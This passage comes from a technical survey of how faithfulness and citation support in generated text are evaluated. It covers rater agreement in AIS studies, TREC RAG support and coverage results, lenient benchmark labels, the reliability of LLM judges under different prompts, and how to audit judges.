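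Taking the majority vote of five raters reduces errors, but by less than it would if raters erred independently, because they tend to have trouble with the same unclear descriptions. If two raters disagree on 8% of ToTTo descriptions, and their errors are independent and equally common, each is wrong about 4% of the time. A majority of five would then be wrong less than once in a thousand descriptions.

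Agreement among raters with the same training also doesn't show that they are right. Rashkin and colleagues compared the raters' answers with the two authors' own on 50 examples each from QReCC and CNN/DailyMail. Alpha for attribution was 0.54 for QReCC and 0.61 for CNN/DailyMail. Alpha for whether a news summary was understandable was −0.04, which is no agreement beyond chance. The authors were usually stricter. In one case, a system answered that John Mayer had created a charity, but the matching sentence in the source gives only the surname. The raters accepted the answer and the authors didn't, apparently because the sentence might mean another Mayer, although the full name appears a little later in the passage. Rashkin and colleagues made no such comparison for ToTTo.

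### The test applied to Lima and Quito

Ana Ruiz's table lists Lima, 1950 and painter. A careful rater would judge the following outputs like this:

| Output | Understandable alone? | Supported by the table? |
|---|---|---|
| ana ruiz was born in quito in 1950 and worked as a painter | yes | no, the table has Lima |
| ana ruiz a painter was born in lima in 1950 | yes | yes |
| ana ruiz who paints for a living came into the world in lima in 1950 | yes | yes |
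| ana ruiz was born in lima in 1950 and worked as a painter in paris | yes | no, the table doesn't mention Paris |
| she was born in lima in 1950 | no, it doesn't say who | rating already over |
| ana ruiz is a painter | yes | yes |

ROUGE-1 scored the Quito sentence higher than the reordered Lima sentence (0.92 to 0.87). The AIS rater rejects the Quito sentence and accepts the Lima one, and doesn't need a reference to do so. The odd wording of "came into the world" doesn't affect the rating, because the rater compares meanings.

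To reject the first sentence, the rater has to find the word "quito" and so knows exactly where the error is, but a plain "no" doesn't record it. Rashkin and colleagues required written reasons only during training and the pilot. A developer who wants to know whether a system tends to get birthplaces or birth years wrong should keep collecting those reasons or have people check each atomic fact.

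### What raters ignore

Raters ignore mistakes in the source, so a description that repeats a mistyped birth year passes. They also ignore whether an answer is useful. In one conversation, a user asked in what era the British Invasion in music took place, and the system listed bands at the forefront of it. The source has the same list, so the reply passed, although it doesn't answer the question.

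An output can also be attributable without covering everything it should. Under the instructions for tables, a description passes even if it misses the highlighted cells, as long as the table supports what it does say. "Ana Ruiz is a painter" therefore does as well as a sentence that reports the whole table. Because an output can score well on AIS, as on FActScore, by saying little, a study also needs to measure coverage. For a table, this can be the share of the relevant cells that the output reports correctly. "Ana Ruiz is a painter" reports two out of four, the name and the occupation.

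### Checking citations in generated answers

Researchers now use much the same test on systems that search for documents and write answers that cite them. Interest in such systems grew quickly after the AIS paper, and Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, found 28 relevant papers from 2023 and 96 from 2024. In 96% of the studies they surveyed, the systems cite ordinary text. Citing tables remains rare.

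The largest human check comes from TREC, a yearly competition for search systems that the US standards institute NIST organizes. In 2024, 45 systems answered questions from a collection of web pages and cited passages for their sentences. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, report almost 11,000 judgments by NIST's assessors of whether a cited passage supports its sentence. For 6,742 of these, the assessors worked without suggestions from a model:

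| Judgment | Share |
|---|---|
| Full support | 41% |
| Partial support | 25% |
| No support | 35% |

Under the AIS rule, only the 41% would pass. Thakur and colleagues give half credit for partial support, which raises the figure to 53%.

They calculate two scores from these judgments. Let $s_i$ be 1, 0.5 or 0 for sentence *i*, depending on how well its citation supports it, and 0 if it has none. If an answer has *n* sentences, *c* of them with a citation, then

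$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i s_i}{c}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i s_i}{n}$$

Suppose an answer has three sentences, one fully supported, one partially supported and one without a citation. Its precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and its recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5. One of the organizers' own systems, which used GPT-4o, had a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.40, so roughly four in ten of its sentences had no citation.

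The assessors checked only the first passage each sentence cited, to save money. This probably makes some systems look worse than they are. If a sentence takes a birthplace from one page and a birth year from another, the first page alone supports it only partially.

Other studies check individual claims. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) had 13 annotators examine 983 claims and 1,146 citations in answers about humanitarian crises. The sources didn't support 13% of the claims, and 24% of the citations were faulty. The citation error rate is higher partly because a superfluous citation counts as an error even when the sources support the claim. Another common fault was a claim that followed from combining several passages but wasn't stated in any of them. AIS raters could accept such a claim, just as they could accept 558 minutes for the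 trilogy.

A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a wrong or unnecessary citation from a false claim, which is harder to fix. In *CiteEval* (2025), annotators first classify each sentence by type, which determines whether they edit its citations. They make any edits to improve the citations before rating the original ones.

Human checks are slow mainly because people have to read the source. Raters in the AIS experiments also reported this, especially when what they were looking for was not there. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) measured how much a more exact citation helps. Three annotators judged 255 claims from each of three multi-document summarization systems, without knowing which system had written each claim. They agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.68.

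| What the system cites | Claims with full support | Time to check a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 68% | 31 seconds |
| Short spans of text | 82% | 14 seconds |
| Short spans, chosen separately for each claim | 89% | 9 seconds |

Citing a few words instead of a passage accounts for most of the time saved. The last system was quicker to check than the second, but its citations were also shorter (22 tokens per claim instead of 34), so the experiment doesn't show that choosing spans claim by claim itself makes checking faster.

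### Support and coverage together

In the 2025 round of TREC, NIST's assessors measured coverage as well as support. They edited lists of the facts that a good answer should contain, with the essential ones marked, and checked which of them each answer fully stated. These are results for three of the systems in Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*:

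| System | Citation precision | Essential facts covered |
|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 6% |
| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | 0.48 | 29% |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 39% |

The system with the best-supported sentences covered the fewest essential facts of the 20 systems that people assessed for coverage, and the one with the best coverage had rather poor citations. This isn't a strict trade-off, because several systems did badly on both. Over all 20, the correlation between citation precision and coverage is −0.14, so knowing one says very little about the other. (The assessors checked support on 17 questions and coverage on 22, which adds some noise.)

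One way to use both measures is to average them. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark for long research reports whose final score is the mean of four parts: coverage of the necessary points, relevance, citation precision and citation recall. The benchmark includes relevance because the systems studied strayed off topic more often than they made things up. But a report that is perfectly cited and always on topic would score 0.75 even if it covered none of the necessary points.

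*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a fact counts as covered only if the citations also support the sentence that states it. A report that includes few facts scores low even if its citations are good, and so does one that includes every fact without support. For Ana Ruiz's table, "ana ruiz is a painter" would get credit for two of the four cells. The Quito sentence would get no credit if judged as a whole, because its one error leaves it without full support, but it would get credit for three of the four cells if each fact were judged separately.

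## How reliable human checks are, and whether model judges can replace them

AIS raters are supposed to fail a whole biography for one unsupported detail. Most collections of human faithfulness labels for summaries follow the same rule, and researchers use these collections to test metrics and train classifiers. If raters pass texts that are mostly right, a metric that does the same will look better than one that catches every error.

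Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether raters apply the rule and found signs that they often don't.

### One unsupported sentence in three

A summary might have three sentences, of which the source supports only the first two. If each supported sentence scores 1 and each unsupported one scores 0, the strict rule takes the minimum, 0, and the summary fails. The mean is 0.67, and a rater who goes by overall impression may well pass the summary.

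Most benchmarks record raters' judgments as only one label per summary, so Zhang and colleagues had five small open language models label the sentences: three sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They calculated the minimum and the mean of the sentence labels for each summary, then checked which correlated better with the label for the whole summary.

With a flawless judge, this comparison would show which rule the raters follow. Let each of *M* sentences have an independent probability *p* of being supported. The labels of a strict rater then have a correlation of 1 with the minimum, and their correlation with the mean is

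$$\sqrt{\frac{M\,p^{M-1}}{1+p+p^2+\dots+p^{M-1}}}$$

which is always below 1. For three sentences and *p* = 0.8, it is 0.89. For a lenient rater who passes any summary with at least two supported sentences out of three, the correlation is 0.35 with the minimum and 0.73 with the mean.

These are the results on four benchmarks. The correlations are for Qwen3 32B, the most accurate judge overall.

| Benchmark | Texts | Sentences per text | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Judges for which the mean did better |
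|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 3.6 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

The mixed results on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm don't prove that the raters there were strict. Zhang and colleagues simulated strict and lenient raters and found that, even if lenient raters supplied 60% of the labels on AggreFact-CNN, the mean's correlation would be only 0.03 higher. On DiverSumm, the two correlations would be equal with 40% lenient labels.

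The comparison depends on model judges, which make mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues labelled the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark by hand, the judges disagreed with their labels on 10 to 29% of the sentences. Such mistakes affect the minimum sentence score more than the mean, because one false alarm can fail a summary. A judge with a 13% error rate passes all three sentences of a faithful summary only 66% of the time. Noise alone could therefore make the mean look better than the minimum, even if every rater were strict.

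To rule this out, they calculated how error-prone a judge would have to be for the mean to overtake the minimum under strict raters. The limit is 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, and for the other two benchmarks no error rate below 50% would be high enough. All the measured error rates are below these limits. They report that the confidence intervals are too, but in their table the intervals extend past the limit for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN and for three on AggreFact-Other.

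The two benchmarks with uniform results also have problems. Nobody rated the summaries in HaluEval. Its builders assumed the CNN/DailyMail references were faithful and had ChatGPT write the unfaithful versions. That result therefore can't show how raters judge summaries, although it fits Rashkin and colleagues' finding that many of these references contain unsupported material. In AggreFact-Other, the software that split the texts often produced fragments, and the annotator could judge only 28 of the 61 sampled sentences. For two of the five judges, passing a text if *any* of its sentences is supported matched the labels better than the mean did. A sensible rater wouldn't use that rule, so fragments or judge errors probably explain part of the pattern.

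The manual review is better evidence that some labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues took summaries that were labelled faithful but contained a sentence all five judges had flagged, and compared the flagged sentences with the source.

| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" texts that all five judges flagged | Flagged sentences that the review confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
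| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

One summary described a football team's back-to-back wins over Arsenal and West Brom, but the source supported only the West Brom win. Another ended with a "click here" link to Manchester United news. On AggreFact-CNN, the confirmed errors affect less than 2% of the faithful labels. The true share could be higher, because the reviewers checked only summaries that all five judges had flagged. The reviewers were the paper's authors, and they could tell which sentences the judges had flagged.

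Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test on two datasets in which people had labelled single sentences. They split each sentence into about five claims, and averaging the claim labels worked better than taking the lowest one for every judge on both datasets. They also checked 20 sentences that people had accepted and all five judges had rejected, and found a real error in nine. One sentence got a digit wrong in the number of a city resolution, and another reported "the ayes have it" as unanimous support. The review didn't confirm an error in the other 11, so judges can be too strict even when they all agree.

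The review shows that people pass texts with local errors, but the correlations are only weak evidence that they do so by averaging. Either way, taking the majority vote of several raters, as the AIS studies do, can't correct a leniency that the raters share. A classifier trained on their labels, as StATA was, may learn this leniency too.

### What counts as supported

Raters can also disagree because nobody has told them how much outside knowledge they may use. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) give the example of an article which says that Jack Nicklaus in 1963 became the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and that he collected a sixth in 1986. A summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan will accept this, but a reader who doesn't know that the Masters winner gets a green jacket can't confirm it from the article. Ding and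 colleagues criticise AIS for not taking such differences between raters into account.

They therefore add a category called Out-Dependent. If *D* is the document, *E* is knowledge of the outside world and *s* is the sentence, then *s* is Out-Dependent when

$$D \nvDash s \quad\text{and}\quad D \cup E \vDash s$$

That is, *s* doesn't follow from the document alone, but does follow from the document and outside knowledge together. "Ana Quispe was born in the capital of Peru" would belong here, because the table gives her birthplace only as Lima. Another category, Ambiguous, is for sentences with several readings that deserve different labels. One summary said that a factory had moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move.

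Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by GPT-5 and other models. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were hallucinated. Across the models, an average of about 9% of sentences were Out-Dependent, meaning that checking them requires outside knowledge. If raters in another study could answer only yes or no, how they interpreted the rules on outside knowledge could change the measured error rate by more than the difference between two good systems.

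Researchers also define hallucination in different ways. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published from 2019 to 2024, including nine of data-to-text systems. Most compared the output with its source, but seven used outside knowledge, and for 11 it was unclear what the raters had compared the output with. Five gave no definition of hallucination. Under one definition, an output scored 0 if it had "no stuff that is not factual" and 1 if it contained a single incorrect item or was gibberish. A rater using that definition would have to fail a sentence that repeats a mistyped birth year from its source, but an AIS rater would pass it.

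The survey also found that 27 of the 64 evaluations gave no figure for agreement between raters, so readers can't tell how reliable those ratings were. Schmidtová and colleagues class the agreement as high in 20 of the others, medium in 15 and low in only two. They suspect that researchers with low agreement tend not to report it, partly because reviewers hold it against them. Only six evaluations gave the raters examples.

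### Long sources, generous scales and confident wording

Annotators agree less when the source is long and the errors are subtle. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers by three language models to questions about supplied documents. The documents average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds and corrected their systematic mistakes, but agreement among three annotators was still only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46. At the end of the training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

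If the labels were yes or no and annotators erred independently, two who agreed would be right about 92% of the time, and a majority of three about 87%. More votes help, but a dataset like this will still contain wrong labels, and even a perfect judge would appear to make mistakes when scored against them. The answers are also harder than average, because Chen and colleagues selected questions on which one of the models scored below 0.1 on ROUGE against the reference answer.

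When most ratings are near the top of a scale, as with the SynthBio biographies, the scale does little to distinguish a text with one error from a text with none. Benchmark builders sometimes convert such ratings to strict labels afterwards. Raters scored the consistency of SummEval's summaries from 1 to 5, and a later benchmark counted a summary as consistent only if every rater had given it a 5. But one rater can give a 4 for a wrong date and another can give a 4 for a slight exaggeration, and the conversion labels both summaries inconsistent.

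Confident writing makes raters miss errors. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models summarise articles, write product descriptions from specifications and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions made some outputs cautious and others assertive. Crowd workers then marked whether each output misrepresented information in the request, which is close to a faithfulness check. Hosking and colleagues also checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves.

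| Style of the output | Crowd workers found an inconsistency | Hosking and colleagues found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowd workers missed many errors in every style, but they missed far more in assertive outputs. The figures in the last column are imprecise because the sample covered five styles, leaving roughly 60 outputs for each figure. The authors' labels may also be biased. Still, the crowd workers marked fewer errors in the assertive outputs than in the cautious ones, and the authors' labels provide no evidence that the assertive outputs had fewer errors.

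In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different request. The workers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also rated it as less factual, even though they had been told to judge its truth regardless of the request. Apparently a poor first impression affects judgments that should be independent of it. A good first impression probably raises the factuality ratings of a fluent, well-organised biography.

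### Ways to get better human labels

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest collecting a label for every sentence and letting a program apply the strict rule. Chen and colleagues did this for TRIVIA+. Annotators marked each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (a remark that makes no claim relevant to the question), and the whole answer received the strictest label of any of its sentences. In their example, the second of three sentences in an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg says there were over 50,000 casualties. The excerpt doesn't give a number, so the whole answer counts as unfaithful. A rater who had to give one label to the whole answer could easily have marked it faithful.

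The method takes longer, and it didn't change the ranking of systems in Rashkin and colleagues' trial, so it is most useful when the labels for individual texts matter, for example when testing or training a model judge. It can still miss an error inside a long sentence, or two sentences that are each accurate but misleading together.

Written rules about outside knowledge also help. The TRIVIA+ guidelines let annotators do arithmetic and look up general terms, but not look up specific people, dates or events. One answer called Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar, but the article gave only his surname and no job title. Under the guidelines, annotators should mark this as not mentioned, even though a quick search would confirm it. Ding and colleagues require annotators who use the Out-Dependent label to link to the outside evidence.

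In the first round, Chen and colleagues had two people label each sentence. If the two disagreed, two more people labelled it, then another two if there was still no clear majority. For the second round, Chen and colleagues removed the weakest annotators, using a statistical model that estimates each person's reliability from all the votes.

Finding the evidence took Ding and colleagues' annotators most of their time, so to reduce the searching, their annotation tool highlights passages that seem relevant to the sentence being checked. Annotators may then read only what the tool highlights, and the TRIVIA+ guidelines warn against relying on marked passages alone.

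### Entailment models and language models as judges

Two kinds of program compare an output with its source. One is an entailment model, which takes the source as the premise and the output, or one sentence of it, as the hypothesis. It returns the probability that the hypothesis follows from the premise, and the researcher sets a threshold, often 0.5, below which the text counts as unsupported. The score comes with no explanation, so a low score for a whole text doesn't show which detail caused it. Two such models also did poorly on FreshTab's tables.

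A model judge is a general language model given instructions, the source and the output. Chen and colleagues used a typical prompt. They gave the judge the article, the question and the answer, and asked whether the article alone was enough to verify every part of the answer. Claims that went "beyond reasonable inference" counted as hallucinations. The judge wrote out its reasoning before giving one of two labels.

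With this prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, agreed with the annotators on 74.9% of the TRIVIA+ answers. It found 82% of the unfaithful answers, but 40% of the answers it flagged were faithful. It also did worse on long sources, with an F score of 0.71 for documents under 1,000 characters and 0.62 for those over 5,000. The 74.9% is not directly comparable with the 77% for a single annotator, because the annotators labelled sentences and the judge labelled whole answers.

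Model judges can be too literal. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) examined interpretations of remarks from qualitative research. The judge gave low faithfulness scores to inferences that people found accurate, often because the speaker had not stated them. It also gave top scores to responses that repeated the topic of the remark but hardly interpreted it. Metrics that count shared words have a similar weakness, though a model judge can presumably understand the text. Table descriptions need less interpretation, but a judge could still give a low score to a sentence that draws a correct conclusion from several cells.

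Partial support is difficult for both model judges and people to assess. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with NIST's assessors on the TREC citations and found that they differed mainly on partially supported sentences. In *AuthTrace* (2026), which uses a scale from 0 to 3, most disagreements between the judge and a human annotator were also about whether an answer deserved a 1 or a 2.

### How the instructions change the verdict

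A model judge's strictness depends heavily on its instructions. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, using 300 questions from three datasets, each answered by Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. One annotator labelled all 900 answers as correct or hallucinated, and a second independently labelled 300 of them. The two agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81.

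As in *The Illusion of Progress*, the datasets supply only a short reference answer. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish two criteria. Let *R* be the reference answer and *c* a claim in the model's answer. By the faithfulness criterion, the answer is a hallucination if

$$\text{for some } c:\quad R \nvDash c$$

and by the correctness criterion it is a hallucination only if

$$\text{for some } c:\quad R \vDash \neg c \ \text{ or } c \text{ is a specific claim that is untrue}$$

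In the earlier example, the reference is "1813" and the answer says that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and that it was published in 1813. The answer fails the first criterion because the reference doesn't mention Austen, but it passes the second because she did write the book.

The annotator applied the correctness criterion to 900 answers and considered 499 correct and 401 hallucinated. Seven model judges labelled the same answers twice, once with a prompt for each criterion. The table gives results for four of the judges and three other methods, with kappa averaged over the three models that wrote the answers.

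| Method | Kappa with the human labels | Correct answers rejected (of 499) | Hallucinated answers missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 0.19 | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 0.72 | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 0.72 | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt | 0.74 | 54 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini, faithfulness prompt | 0.41 | 255 | 15 |
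| GPT-5-mini, correctness prompt | 0.72 | 58 | 66 |
| Llama 3 8B, faithfulness prompt | 0.29 | 216 | 108 |
| Llama 3 8B, correctness prompt | 0.33 | 26 | 260 |
| Entailment model, threshold 0.5 | 0.04 | 468 | 6 |
| ROUGE-L, threshold from other data | 0.40 | 63 | 195 |
| BERTScore, threshold from other data | 0.40 | 146 | 123 |

The judges' kappa on individual sets of answers ranged from 0.02 to 0.78. GPT-5.4 had both the lowest value, on Mistral's answers with the faithfulness prompt, and the highest, on Llama's answers with the correctness prompt.

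To check that the criterion, rather than the prompt's length or structure, caused the change, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a more structured faithfulness prompt and a shorter correctness prompt for GPT-5-mini. Neither made a detectable difference. They also removed the additional material from answers and reran the faithfulness prompt. The share of correct answers rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so harmless additions had caused more than half of the false alarms.

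The human labels measure correctness, so the low figure for GPT-5.4 doesn't show that it is a bad judge of faithfulness. A strict faithfulness judge should reject the mention of Jane Austen when the source consists only of "1813". Likewise, the high figure for Claude Opus 4.7 with the faithfulness prompt may mean that it was too lenient, since it behaved almost as if it had received the other instructions. Valjakka and colleagues leave a comparison with human faithfulness labels to future work. Without that comparison, the study mainly shows that two strong models can apply the same instructions very differently.

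The entailment model rejected 94% of the correct answers, because hardly any full sentence follows from a one-word reference. It has no instructions to change, and lowering its threshold to 0.01, the best value for these data, raised its average kappa only to 0.33. This problem would be less severe with a full table as the premise, but the model would still reject every true statement that adds to the table, which is right when checking faithfulness but wrong when checking correctness.

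Small model judges also have a limit that better instructions don't remove. Llama 3 8B applied the correctness rule properly in simple test cases but accepted most of the hallucinations in the real answers.

### How often judges and people agree

Studies from 2026 report agreement of around 90% between strong judges and people, but the meaning of such a figure depends on the sample. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), which concerns statements about a model's goals and not descriptions of a source, gives a clear illustration. People answered yes to 122 of 130 statements. Two judges labelled the same statements:

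| Judge | Agreement with people | Kappa | "Yes" cases recognised | Other cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.2% | 0.69 | 119 of 122 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5 | 93.8% | 0.18 | 121 of 122 | 1 of 8 |

A program that always answered yes would also agree with people 93.8% of the time. The two judges look similar by percentage agreement, but GPT-5 missed seven of the eight bad outputs. Eight cases are too few to rank the judges, but they show why a study should report how many bad outputs a judge caught.

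*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) avoids this problem by using samples in which one of the judges, Gemini 3 Flash, had labelled about half of the claims unsupported. Three judges agreed with one annotator on 90.1 to 95.0% of the claims, and with another on 80.4 to 90.2%. In balanced samples, these ranges correspond roughly to kappas of 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.8. The annotators agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled, so the judges agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. Part of the disagreement was about strictness, since the first annotator had accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 flagged as overstated or unsupported.

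In *AuthTrace*, an annotator checked two samples of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions that a judge had made about individual pieces of evidence, and agreed with 91.2% and 88.4% of them. The annotator was reviewing decisions the judge had already made, which probably raises the figures a little. Valjakka and colleagues report a best average kappa of 0.74, somewhat below the 0.81 between their annotators.

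Agreement between two model judges can be much lower. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) compared ways of building systems that search documents and answer questions from them. GPT-5.1 scored the faithfulness of the answers, which it had also written. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them instead, the absolute scores changed, but the four main designs ranked in the same order. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 220 of the examples with the same instructions, and its scores had a correlation of 0.44 and a kappa of 0.35 with GPT-5.1's.

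Averaging explains how the rankings can hold despite such weak agreement on single answers, as it did for BLEU. It also means that a faithfulness score of, say, 0.9 has no fixed meaning unless the study names the judge and the prompt.

### Routine checks and audits

Cost is the obvious argument for letting model judges do the routine work. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, needed scores for 20,000 combinations of a query and a search method at the Danish national encyclopedia. An open model, Qwen3 32B, rated the answers for faithfulness and relevance, and a second Qwen model repeated the evaluation as a check. At the 194 seconds that AIS raters needed for a table description, a single human rating of each would take about 1,080 hours. (Two models from the same family may share mistakes, so the repetition is weaker evidence than a human sample would be.)

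A better argument for model judges is that when they disagree with human labels, the labels are often wrong. Thakur and colleagues asked another person to rejudge cases where GPT-4o and the NIST assessors disagreed, and that person sided with GPT-4o more often than with the first assessor. Some assessors had missed support in the passage because they hadn't read it carefully. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used model judges to find suspicious labels in fact-checking benchmarks. Five of its authors then reviewed those labels and found 117 wrong ones and 159 ambiguous cases. If a judge agrees with careless raters 85% of the time, some of the disagreements will be the raters' mistakes.

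Schmidtová and colleagues argue for keeping human evaluation because people bring expertise in fields such as medicine and law, notice kinds of error that nobody had thought to define, and can assess whether a text is useful to its readers. They also point out that a model judge needs human validation for each new dataset or task. But the use of model judges is growing quickly. Among papers about hallucination, their survey found one that used a model judge in 2023 and 40 in 2024.

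The results of Valjakka and colleagues support this last point most directly. No judge can decide whether Jane Austen's name should count against an answer, because that depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Somebody has to choose the criterion, write it down with examples, and check that the judge applies it. Once that is done, the evidence favours using a strong judge to compare systems on short sources, where the best judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. There is much less evidence for using judges on long documents, cases of partial support, or single high-stakes texts.

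Ding and colleagues suggest dividing the checking by difficulty. A program could approve with high confidence the many summary sentences that only paraphrase the document, and people would check the minority that need inference or outside knowledge. This would save a lot of time if the program can identify the easy sentences, but the detection methods Ding and colleagues tested were especially poor at recognising Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences.

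An audit of a model judge also has to include texts that the judge passed. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 biographies, flags 100 and passes 900. People recheck all the flagged biographies and a random 100 of the passed ones, and they find unsupported statements in 90 of the flagged biographies and 5 of the passed ones. The judge was right in 185 of the 200 rechecked cases, or 92.5%. But if 5% of all 900 passed biographies contain an unsupported statement, the judge missed about 45 of 135 faulty biographies, or a third.
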